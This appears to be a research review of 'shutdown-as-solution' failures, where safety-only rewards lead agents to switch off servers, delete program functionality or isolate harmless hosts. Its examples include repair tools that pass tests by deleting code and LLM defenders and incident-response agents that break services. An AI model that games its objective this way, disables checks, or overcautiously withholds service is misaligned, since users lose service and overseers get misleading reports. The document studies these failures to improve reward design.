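# Shutdown-as-solution failures and reward designs that penalize loss of service

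## Safety objectives, service and the option of doing nothing

It is easy to make a program perfectly secure if it doesn't have to do anything. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) make this point in *House Rules* when explaining their scoring design for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automated systems found and repaired software flaws without human help. A contestant could have stopped every attack by submitting a program that didn't work, so the designers also measured whether each repaired program still did its job. The point is familiar in computer security. According to a footnote in *Securing Java*, a book on Java security, the most secure machine is always off, with its hard disk wiped, in a hole full of concrete, which also makes it useless.

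An agent told to keep a system safe may be a trained program, an automatic controller or a human operator. If its instructions mention only harm, it can often satisfy them completely by switching the system off. Nobody can break into a server that is off, and a car that never leaves the garage can't hit anyone on the road. A shutdown-as-solution failure occurs when the agent shuts the system down although a better option was available.

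Shutting a service down is sometimes the right choice. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, compares two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the application keeps running. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down during the repair is appropriate, because the exposure could destroy users' trust. Judging whether a shutdown is justified requires some measure of both the harm it prevents and the harm from losing the service.

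### Agents, policies and rewards

Much of the research on this problem uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a high score. The program is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses using a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward tends to rise. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts.

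Network defence is a common example in this subject. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to describe the usual set-up. A defending agent looks after a network of computers, or hosts, while a simulated attacker tries to break into them. The agent may see as little as one bit per host, which shows whether monitoring tools have detected a compromise. Its actions are broad commands such as scanning or restoring a host. In the paper's sample reward, the agent loses 2 points when the attacker compromises a host and 1 point when the agent restores one, and it gains 0.1 for leaving the network alone. Training normally takes place in a simulator because the agent's mistakes on a live network would harm real users.

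The mathematical model behind this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that once the present state is known, earlier history does not help predict the future. A defender who sees one bit per host does not see the whole state, so researchers use a "partially observable" version of the model. Partial observability makes good policies harder to learn, but the reward plays the same part in both versions.

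An agent usually has to weigh rewards that arrive at different times. The standard way is to add them up with a discount on the later ones, which gives the expected return of a policy π:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the average over random outcomes when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the first counts about 37% as much as an equal reward at the first step. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. For example, a constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ). An optimal policy is one with the highest J.

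The formula ranks policies only by their rewards, so anything the principal cares about that the rewards leave out has no effect on which policy comes first.

### Service and availability

In the cases that matter here, the rewards tend to leave out service, the useful work that a system does for its users. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference for these terms by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines service as a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. Service is correct when it implements the system's intended function. It should therefore be measured on the users' side of the system boundary, because a server can be powered on and busy but deliver no service if it doesn't respond to any users.

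A system may also have degraded modes, in which users still get slow, limited or emergency service. A single scale can represent these levels of service, from 0 when the system is off to 1 when it delivers full service. The scale is crude, since users may need some functions far more than others, but it is enough to show whether an objective takes service into account.

Avižienis and colleagues define availability as readiness for correct service. Engineers measure it as either the share of time a system is up or the share of requests that succeed. On the first measure, Google calculates that a 99.99% target allows 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. On the second, the same target allows 250 failures in a day with 2.5 million requests. Google prefers to count requests because a service spread across the world is nearly always up somewhere, so its uptime is not very informative. But counting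 requests gives every failure equal weight, even though a failed sign-up by a new user matters more than a failed automatic check for new email.

These measures can miss service lost when an agent shuts a system down. Avižienis and colleagues separate a service outage, which follows from a failure, from a service shutdown, which is an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it. Google likewise concentrates on *unplanned* downtime, and it counted scheduled maintenance of one of its advertising systems as planned. The distinction makes sense for human operators, who have usually weighed the consequences before they schedule a halt. But an agent with permission to stop a server also halts it intentionally and with authority. An availability measure that counts only unplanned downtime could stay at 100% while such an agent kept the server off all year. To catch this behaviour,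 the principal has to count all lost service, whatever the reason.

### Safety objectives, null policies and safe states

A safety objective is a measure of harm, to the system or by it, that an agent is instructed to keep low. Examples include compromises, collisions and fires. The term is broader than "safety" in the engineering taxonomy, which means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment and is separate from security. It is also narrower than security, which Avižienis and colleagues define as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability for authorized actions. By that definition, a program that is not running is not secure, because its authorized users cannot use it. The contest designers' remark about "perfect security" refers only to resistance to attack, as does an instruction such as "minimize compromises".

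Hicks and colleagues describe the general goal of network defence as a system that keeps meeting its users' demands while its hosts remain uncompromised. Their sample reward doesn't directly measure whether those demands are met, and its penalty for restoring a host is at best a rough proxy for the disruption to users. They also warn about training environments that contain an attacker but no simulated users. An agent trained in one may learn to defend the network well while badly disrupting normal traffic, because it never encountered such traffic in training.

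Computer scientists formalize the same imbalance by dividing the requirements on a program into safety properties, which rule out bad events, and liveness properties, which require something good to happen eventually. If a run of a program satisfies a safety property, the same run frozen at any point also satisfies it. Stopping therefore can't break a safety property that has held so far, but it can break a liveness property, such as the requirement that every request eventually gets an answer. A deadline such as "answer within one second" is formally a safety property, because missing it is a definite bad event. But freezing the program preserves that property only if the clock freezes too, and since real clocks keep running, a stopped server misses its deadlines.

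Under a null policy, the system delivers no service because it is off, stands still or refuses every request. The agent may still be busy, for example blocking connections and stopping programs on a server. An idle agent, by contrast, can let a running server keep answering requests, and the 0.1 points for leaving the network alone reward this inaction.

In industrial control engineering, the safe state is the condition a system should go to when something goes wrong. Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* quotes the definition in IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industries, as the "state of the process when safety is achieved". In practice, this usually means switching the system off. Pilz, a maker of industrial safety equipment, describes the safe state of today's safety control systems as one without power, in which all hazardous movement has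 stopped. For a metal press or a robot arm, the safe state is therefore effectively the same as the null policy, which is reasonable for such machines.

Stopping a system does not always make it safe. According to Instrumentation Tools, some processes are in a safe state only while they keep running, and others must pass through several intermediate states to reach one. Cutting the engines of an aircraft in flight does not make it safe. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish fail-halt systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts, from fail-safe systems, whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as large as the benefit of correct service. Whether stopping is safe depends on what the system was doing for people, so a hospital ventilator that reliably stops when it detects a fault is fail-halt but not fail-safe.

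### The three-mode server

In a small invented example, an agent chooses one of three modes for a server at the start of each hour. In full mode, the server offers all its functions. In restricted mode, it switches off some of the riskier ones and delivers 0.8 of full service. In the third mode, it is off. Each compromise causes the principal a loss of 10 units. For simplicity, at most one compromise can happen in an hour, and technicians restore the server before the next hour begins, so a compromise in one hour doesn't affect the next.

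| Mode | Service | Chance of compromise per hour | Expected cost of compromises per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Restricted | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the principal tells the agent to minimize compromises, and the agent's reward is −10 for every hour with a compromise and 0 for every hour without one. The expected reward per hour is then −1 in full mode, −0.2 in restricted mode and 0 when the server is off. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns from staying in each mode forever are −100, −20 and 0, so keeping the server off is the best of the three. Switching between modes does not help, because every hour the server runs lowers the expected return.

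Changing the discount factor or the penalty for a compromise does not help either. A different discount factor scales all three returns equally, so their order does not change. Whether the penalty is 1 unit or 1,000, a system with no compromises still receives no penalty.

Over a day in full mode, the principal should expect 2.4 compromises, with about a 92% chance of at least one. Restricted mode lowers the expected number to 0.48 and the chance of at least one to about 38%, while users keep four-fifths of their service. Going from restricted mode to off removes the remaining 0.48 expected compromises and all of the remaining service. Under the instruction to minimize compromises, both the step to restricted mode and the step to off are improvements.

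That objective leaves out the loss of service, because the returns are calculated without the service column. They would still be −100, −20 and 0 if restricted mode delivered 0.99 of full service instead of 0.8, or if the server carried emergency calls that lives depended on. An agent that chose off would have made no error of learning or arithmetic. The principal would also see no sign of trouble in the reward log, which would show only zeros, the best possible result.

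A designer can make the agent take service into account in three ways, which later sections compare. The first is to penalize the agent for lost service. The second is to penalize it for changing its environment, on the view that switching off a working server is a large change. The third is to set limits, either by capping expected harm while the agent maximizes service or by requiring a minimum level of service while it minimizes harm.

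## When a shutdown is a failure, and why optimization leads to it

A server that is off looks the same whether the decision to stop it was wise or foolish. For a shutdown to count as a shutdown-as-solution failure, three conditions must hold:

1. The agent is pursuing a safety objective for a system.
2. It improves the safety measure by withdrawing some or all of that system's service.
3. A feasible alternative would have been better by the principal's own standard.

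A case counts as a shutdown-as-solution failure only if the loss of service is what improves the measure. An agent can also lower the count of compromises by disabling the sensor that records them, but that is tampering, a different problem, because the server stays exposed and users keep their service.

An alternative is feasible if the agent could have chosen it with the permissions, information and time it had. The principal's own standard is how the principal would rank the options after considering both harm and service. The reward can't serve as this standard, because a faulty reward may rank the shutdown first, as it does for the three-mode server.

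Suppose that server's principal values an hour of full service at 0.5 units and an hour of restricted service in proportion, at 0.4. Subtracting the expected harm from compromises leaves −0.5 for full mode, 0.2 for restricted mode and 0 for off. Switching off is a failure because restricted mode is better. Shutdown would be right if the server had no restricted mode. It would also be right if an hour of full service were worth less than 0.25 units, since restricted service would then be worth less than the expected harm from the compromises it allows.

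Few principals have such a figure to hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of the rewards that researchers use to train self-driving cars, describes a way to work one out. It considers a trip that succeeds, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked, and looks for the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

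Here G is the value of each outcome. If a principal values a successful trip at 1, a parked car at 0 and a crash at −999, then p is 0.999, which corresponds to one crash per 1,000 trips. A car that stays parked to avoid a risk smaller than this commits the failure. When the risk is larger, staying parked is the right decision, and human drivers sometimes make it in severe weather.

### Alarms, intrusions and orders

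A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts down the reactor when instruments show a dangerous condition, stopping the chain reaction within seconds. If the cooling really has failed, the shutdown is not a failure, even though it stops the plant from producing electricity, because continuing to run would risk damage far worse than the lost output.

A trip on a false alarm is harder to judge. With hindsight, the plant should have kept running, but the protection system had only its instrument readings to go on. Suppose an accident would do 10,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary trip. Tripping is then right whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 in 10,000. If an alarm indicates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, 999 out of 1,000 trips on that alarm will be unnecessary, but all of them will be the right decision. A trip on a false alarm is a failure only if something better was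 possible at the time, such as checking a second sensor before the danger could grow. Sometimes only the designer had a better option, such as fitting that sensor or choosing a less sensitive threshold, and then the fault lies in the design.

During a real intrusion, a defending agent may cut a server off from the network. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, accepts that an agent's action may harm a friendly computer, and weighs that risk against the losses that could follow from doing nothing. If an attacker is copying customer records and only isolation will stop it, isolating the server is justified even though every user loses access. Isolation is a failure if the agent could have ended the intrusion and kept the server running. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, describe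 one way to do this, by removing the malicious process and leaving the machine online. But the agent must first monitor the machine to identify the process, which takes time.

Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, studied two of the best entries in CAGE Challenge 2, a contest to defend a simulated network. The agents could "restore" a machine to a clean state, which disrupts its work. If an intruder had not yet gained administrator-level control, they could instead "remove" the intruder without disrupting the machine. About 65–70% of the restore actions were used on machines where removal would have worked just as well.

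That figure probably overstates the number of failures. Claypoole and colleagues could see the true state of every machine, but the agents had only partial information. An agent that could not tell how much control the intruder had might reasonably restore the machine to be sure. It could also have used a turn to analyse the machine first, though this would have caused a delay. The disruption was also small, one time step on one machine, so these are at most mild failures.

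An agent that switches a system off on its principal's orders is not pursuing its own safety objective, and if the order was unwise, the mistake is the principal's. Much research on shutdown concerns the opposite worry, that an agent will resist such an order. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), that research aims at agents that give their own shutdown the same value people give it, or are at least indifferent to it. An agent whose objective favours the off state would obey every shutdown order, but it would also shut down without being asked.

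Sabotage differs in purpose, because a saboteur wants the service to stop and any improvement in safety is incidental. The two can look identical from outside, so an investigator would have to vary the circumstances to tell them apart. If the agent still stops the server when a shutdown would make the safety metric worse, the safety objective does not explain its behaviour.

### What happens to a value the objective leaves out

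*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model of an agent working for a principal to explain why an agent would actively withdraw service. An agent's indifference to whatever its objective leaves out doesn't explain this on its own.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has L attributes, and the principal prefers more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible. Raising any attribute brings the world closer to that limit, and at the limit the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value, its floor. The agent's proxy objective increases with some attributes and omits the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

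To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The agent could reduce it a little and use the room this frees under the constraint to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

For example, let x be protection from harm and y be service, both at least 0, with x² + y² no greater than 100. The principal values x + y, but the proxy includes only x. Suppose the agent starts at x = 2 and y of about 9.8, a total of 11.8, and trades service for protection. The total rises to about 14.1, when x and y are both about 7.1, then falls to 10, when x is 10 and y is 0. A principal who checked only the early results would conclude that the agent was doing well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in a model of a content recommendation system with four attributes.

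Reaching the floor isn't always bad, as the paper points out, since the principal may care little about what was lost. A second theorem gives conditions under which it is disastrous. The main one is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility u, the possible states worth at least u to the principal form a compact set.) Pick any level of utility, however low. If the main condition holds and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to that level.

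The assumption that service trades off against protection often holds, because every function a server offers its users is also something an attacker can try to exploit. On the three-mode server, giving up the first 0.2 of service prevents four times as many compromises as giving up the remaining 0.8, but the proxy rewards both steps.

Optimizing for safety does not favor shutdown when the service itself prevents harm. Switching off a hospital ventilator, for example, worsens measured safety. Shutdown also has no advantage once harm is already zero. If restricted mode allowed no compromises, the agent would gain nothing by switching from it to off, although it would have no reason to avoid off either.

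Service also can't fall below zero, so the loss from switching off an ordinary server is limited, unlike the losses in the second theorem. Switching off the three-mode server leaves its principal worse off than running it in full mode only if an hour of full service is worth more than 1 unit. The losses can be much greater when people's lives depend on the service. For most systems, then, the model supports the claim that optimization drives service towards zero when the reward omits it, but it doesn't show how much this hurts the principal.

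Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the agent eventually pushes the proxy as high as it will go. A weak learner may never discover the shutdown, and an agent without permission to stop the server can't carry it out. Better training or wider permissions can therefore expose a fault in the objective that was there from the start.

People can also arrive at shutdown by considering only the worst case. In a later part of the model, the principal may revise the proxy or send an OFF signal at regular intervals. A principal who judges each choice only by its worst possible outcome should send OFF immediately, for a gain of exactly zero, because an agent left running might destroy something valuable for a tiny improvement in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result "unsatisfying" and then assume an agent that doesn't waste resources. Considering only the worst case has the same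 effect here as considering only harm, since both leave out the benefits of running the system.

### Penalties that stop when the episode ends

The theorem is about what an objective contains, but the way training adds up rewards can also favour stopping, even when the objective has nothing to do with safety. Reinforcement learning usually divides training into episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task. An episode ends at a time limit or at an event such as success or a crash, and the agent receives no rewards after that.

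Suppose an agent receives −1 at every step of an episode that can last 100 steps. Running to the time limit scores −100. If ending the episode early carries a one-time penalty of K, quitting at the start scores −K, which is better whenever K is below 100. With K = 50, quitting halves the loss. Discounting makes quitting somewhat less attractive because it shrinks the later step penalties but not an exit penalty applied at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 100 step penalties add up to only about 63.4, so quitting scores higher only if K is below that.

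Designers often give the agent a small penalty per step to encourage speed, and this works if the agent can already do the task. An agent that can finish in 30 steps scores −30, which is better than the −50 it would get for quitting. But an agent early in training, which almost never finishes, usually scores −100 if it keeps trying and −50 if it quits, so it may learn to quit before it has a chance to learn the task.

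Whether an agent does best by shutting down depends on the sign of its rewards. In a process that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward changes all returns equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. When episodes can end early, a policy that quits collects the constant fewer times, so the ranking can change. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that the sign matters for an idealized agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The paper treats the agent's termination as a state with zero reward forever. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent running has a negative value, so the best action is one that is certain to end it immediately. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids such actions, provided it has an alternative with positive value.

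In a paper on robots that learn from badly designed rewards, Kobayashi (2023) tested the effect on a simulated double pendulum that an agent must keep upright. He trained one set of agents on the usual rewards, which are positive and at most 10 per step, and another on the same rewards with 10 subtracted at each step. Both sets followed the common convention of assigning zero value to anything after the end of an episode. On the original scale, the average score was about 5,501 with the positive rewards and 36 with the negative ones. With a second learning algorithm, the score fell from 8,662 to 36.

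The effect also appeared in a physical robot, a chain of five motorized joints hanging from a bar, which was meant to learn to swing. Its rewards were always negative, and an episode ended when any motor drew more than 1 ampere. Under the usual convention, the robot learned to reach this cut-off as fast as possible. Kobayashi largely fixed the problem in both the pendulum and the robot by having the algorithm assume a low value after termination.

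The same bias occurs in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. In the common adversarial version, the agent's reward depends on a discriminator, a second program that estimates how likely it is that an action came from the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced the bias to the absorbing state, which represents everything after an episode ends. Most algorithms implicitly gave this state a reward of zero. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the agent's clumsy actions, so rewards tend to be negative, and agents commonly ended episodes early to avoid further penalties instead of imitating the expert.

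Their remedy is to learn a reward r for the absorbing state as well, which adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return when an episode ends. With r = −1 and γ = 0.99, this comes to −99, so stopping is now penalized. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) identifies a weakness in this remedy. If an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task, the agent may fail to tell them apart.

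A bias towards stopping can also look like skill. In the game Lunar Lander, a successful landing ends the episode, so rewards that are always negative happen to encourage the agent to land, as *SQIL* (2019) notes. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second, so an algorithm biased towards stopping does badly on the first and well on the second.

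None of these experiments shows a full shutdown-as-solution failure, because their rewards measured balancing, swinging or imitation rather than harm. But they do show that agents learn to stop when stopping ends a stream of penalties. A penalty for each hour that a system is compromised creates the same incentive. Fixed-length episodes, which CAGE Challenge 2 uses, prevent an agent from escaping penalties by ending the episode early, but they don't help if the agent can switch the system off and earn zero for the rest of the episode, as on the three-mode server.

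### Would a competent designer leave service out?

A natural objection is that no competent designer would forget to account for service, and that anyone who did would notice in the first test that the system never ran. The driving review partly supports this objection. All eight of the research groups in the review that described how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The review found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes and suggests that this tuning had removed them.

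The errors it did find mostly favoured driving too readily. Of nine published rewards, seven scored a trip that ended in a crash halfway above staying parked. The other two would still have favoured driving at a crash rate far above the review's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One defence of such lenient rewards, which the review considers, is that a heavy collision penalty can leave a learner stuck at not moving. Lowering the penalty to get the car moving can produce a reward that tolerates crashes.

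Even so, some published rewards don't account for loss of service. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024) sets the defender's reward at each step to the share of machines that are not compromised. An agent that could take every machine offline and keep it clean would earn the maximum reward. This omission can do damage only if the defender is able to disconnect machines.

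More often, designers include service but measure it badly. Mujtaba and colleagues give the reward for each step of CAGE Challenge 2 as

r = −0.1(h − 1) − s − B − 10·I

where h and s are the numbers of compromised hosts and servers. B is 1 if the defender restores any machine, and I is 1 if the attacker manages to disrupt one. The charge for restoring a machine is meant to represent the disruption to its users, according to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025). But it is always 1, whether the machine is a spare laptop or a server on which the whole organization depends. Hicks and colleagues warn about rewards that treat restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server as equivalent. An agent trained on such a reward has no reason to be more careful with the machine that more people need.

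A measure of service can also miss what makes the service useful. The driving review describes a hypothetical reward for the share of the route completed. Under this reward, a car that always stops halfway has the same average score, 0.5, as a car that completes half of its trips and doesn't start the others. But most passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway.

Small errors of this kind can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which an agent can earn a large reward M at its goal, but must then spend a very long time elsewhere before it can earn M again. If the proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent can average M/20 by staying at that step, more than it would by going on to the goal, so it never goes on. This happens even though the proxy rewards the right goal. The example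 was built to make the effect large, and it doesn't show how common such errors are.

Designers can do better by measuring service from the users' side. The later CAGE Challenge 4 adds simulated users to the network, and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) reports that defenders in the challenge lose points when those users can't reach the resources they need, as happens when a defender shuts everything down. The designer still has to set this penalty relative to the penalty for a compromise. If it is too small, shutting everything down will still score best.

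## Cases in learning systems, program repair and language-model agents

The best-measured cases come from automatic program repair, where tools often "fixed" faulty programs by deleting the parts that failed. Evidence from other fields is weaker. Research on simulated network defence includes many warnings about this kind of failure but few observed cases, and most of the language-model agents that took a service offline did not improve safety by doing so.

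### Program repair by deletion

A program-repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. Some tests fail because of the fault. The rest already pass and are there to catch repairs that break something else. The tool tries small changes to the program, called patches, until every test passes. Its objective is to eliminate failures, and its only measure of service is the set of tests that passed from the start. If no test covers a function, the tool can delete that function without causing any test to fail.

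Researchers call a patch plausible if the patched program passes all the tests, and correct if the patch also fixes the fault properly. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, report what they and two colleagues found when they checked the patches that three early repair tools produced for a benchmark of 105 entries from large open-source programs.

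| Tool | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Entries with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the plausible patches, including all of the correct ones, were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. The tools' developers had counted plausible patches without checking whether they were correct.

The same group then built Kali, a tool that only removes code. Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* that Kali can delete a statement, change a condition so that the program always takes the same branch, or add a return statement that ends a procedure early. Of the 105 benchmark entries, 69 were real faults and the rest were deliberate changes to the programs. Kali produced correct patches for two of the 69, as many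 as AE and one more than GenProg or RSRepair, although those tools could also add and replace code. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), Kali's main purpose was to expose weak test suites.

Long and Rinard note that some patches that passed the tests removed core functions, and that some introduced memory leaks or new security holes. Users could therefore be left with a program that did less and was easier to attack.

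Better tests block most of the bad patches. With at most two extra tests per fault, GenProg could produce only its five correct patches. The extra tests didn't help it find better repairs, and for most faults it produced nothing. Long and Rinard found a related pattern in two newer tools, SPR and Prophet. For most programs, the patches these tools explored typically included hundreds of times as many plausible patches as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times as many. For PHP, whose test suite was about ten times as large as any other in the benchmark, the ratio was typically in the tens. A larger test suite checks more of the service, so fewer harmful patches pass.

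Deletion is sometimes the right repair. Kali fixed one PHP fault by changing a condition so that the program always skipped a block of code in a text-comparison function. PHP's developers had removed the same block, so the two patches had the same effect. Ginelli and colleagues analysed nearly 2,000 failed builds (attempts to compile and test a program) from 674 Java projects, using a Java version of Kali. They concluded that deletion is often not enough to fix a fault but can help developers find the cause. For example, if a developer changes a feature and forgets to update its tests, a deletion that undoes the change makes the tests pass, which suggests that the tests are out of date.

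Only some of these deletions count as shutdown-as-solution failures. A failing test is a measure of harm in a loose sense, and removing functionality makes the test pass, so the first two conditions roughly hold. The third condition, that a better alternative was feasible, depends on the patch. For the PHP fault, deletion was as good as the developers' own repair. For some other faults, the three early tools could not have made a better repair, because the correct patches that SPR and Prophet found required changes those tools could not make. But a tool could always leave the program unchanged, and many developers would rather live with a minor fault than lose a core function. The published counts don't show how often deletions removed a core function to fix a minor fault.

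Newer repair agents use language models, and they still have trouble protecting a program without breaking it. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tested 20 combinations of repair agent and model on security flaws in software that uses language models. One set of tests checked whether a patch blocked attacks, and another checked whether the program still worked. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two sets. This figure includes both patches that stopped the attack but broke the program and patches that kept the program working but left it vulnerable, so it is only an upper limit on how often the agents gave up service for security.

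### Simulated network defence

Network-defence objectives fit the definition more closely, since a compromise is plainly a harm, but observed cases are much harder to find. The warning from Hicks and colleagues that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to disrupt normal traffic comes from an online workshop in November 2025. Participants wrote answers to set questions on a shared whiteboard and then discussed them, and the organizers looked for recurring concerns. Because of the workshop's confidentiality rules, the paper doesn't attribute views to individuals. It also gives the warning without citing an experiment in which an agent behaved this way, so the warning should count as expert opinion.

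Hicks and colleagues advise researchers to record where in the network an agent acts and how often it uses each action. These records would reveal the behaviour, which average reward alone can hide.

In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that defenders early in training seriously degrade service for normal users, and that unclear rewards can lead simple agents to disrupt critical services blindly. But their learning curves, from the first two CAGE challenges, show only total reward. This combines penalties for compromises and for disruption, so the curves don't show how much the agents disrupted service. Agents early in training also act largely at random, so any damage they do is weak evidence of how they would behave once trained.

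*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that some agents trained for CAGE Challenge 4, the contest with simulated users, failed to learn an effective policy. It suggests that their shaped rewards, which designers add to guide learning, did not adequately capture the need to keep users connected to services. Another agent in the study learned to restore machines more often in the later phases of its mission, and to analyse machines and remove intruders less often. Restoring is more disruptive, so the agent may have been giving up service for security, but it may also have been responding correctly to deeper intrusions. The unnecessary restores that Claypoole and colleagues counted in CAGE Challenge 2 are firmer evidence, but only of mild failures.

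None of these studies documents a trained agent that protected a network by shutting it down. One likely reason is that some designers anticipated the problem early. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), the defender could isolate machines, but its reward depended partly on how many machines remained reachable from the critical servers. Researchers who see an agent disconnect everything may also correct the reward without publishing the failed version. The lack of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that the behaviour is rare.

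### Language-model defenders in Hack The Box matches

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between teams of language-model agents on Hack The Box, a platform for practising computer attack and defence. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access, so it could shut down any service.

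The defender's objective included keeping services available from the start. The platform repeatedly checked whether each machine's services were running and awarded up to 200 points for availability. The defender's instructions were to patch vulnerabilities, keep services up and back up files before changing them. They also prohibited blocking all incoming connections and included a warning about the availability checks.

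The 23 matches gave 46 deployments, one for each team in each match. The defender patched at least one vulnerability in 25 of them (54.3%). In 11 deployments (23.9%), it also kept full availability. In seven of those 11 (15.2% of all deployments), the opposing attacker also never got in.

Of the 25 defenders that patched something, 14 lost availability points. According to the match scores, ten of the 14 kept at least half of these points, and only one finished with none. Intrusions can't explain most of the losses, because the opposing attacker had no recorded access in ten of the 14 deployments (not the same ten). Patching wasn't the only cause of lost service, since availability also fell in seven of the 21 deployments without a patch.

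According to Balassone and colleagues, defenders often changed settings that were not vulnerable while patching. Some lost availability points because they altered SSH, which administrators use for remote login. People had to redirect the agents' attention. One machine, Illogical, appeared in two matches, and all four of its defenders patched it without an intrusion. Their availability scores were 100, 100, 50 and 0.

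A defending agent on another machine, Opera, showed that better repairs were possible. It found a service running in a debugging mode that an attacker could exploit. It backed up the file, removed the debugging option and restarted the service, which still worked. It also patched two other vulnerabilities and finished with all 200 points.

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 23.9% figure runs from 13.9% to 37.9%. The availability criterion is strict, because a defender that broke a service and then fixed it still counts as having failed, but the intrusion criterion is lenient, because a defender gets credit even if its opponent attacked badly. The study covered only one model, and 15 minutes left little time for careful repairs. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers,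 reports success rates of 20–40% in attack-and-defence scenarios that also required agents to keep services available.

Most of the losses in the Hack The Box matches probably don't meet the second condition of the definition, that withdrawing service is what improves the safety measure. Balassone and colleagues attribute the losses to the agents' limited understanding of the system as a whole. Remote login broke as a side effect of hasty repairs, and there is little sign that defenders closed services to protect them. The study is still useful for judging objectives, because counting only patches would have given more than twice as many successes as also requiring full availability.

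### Agents that respond to intrusions

Tests of incident response, in which an agent has to work out what an intruder has done and stop the attack, come closer to the definition. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four leading models of the time 40 simulated incidents each. The agent could read logs, alerts and emails, and contain a threat by isolating a machine, blocking an internet domain or resetting a user's account. Meanwhile, a simulated attacker moved from a phishing email towards stealing data. Each incident lasted up to 15 steps.

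| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 2.61 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 2.37 |

When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Barnes points out that in a real organization this would take down legitimate services along with the threat. Depending on the model, they checked trusted evidence about the target before only 37.5% to 54.2% of their containment actions.

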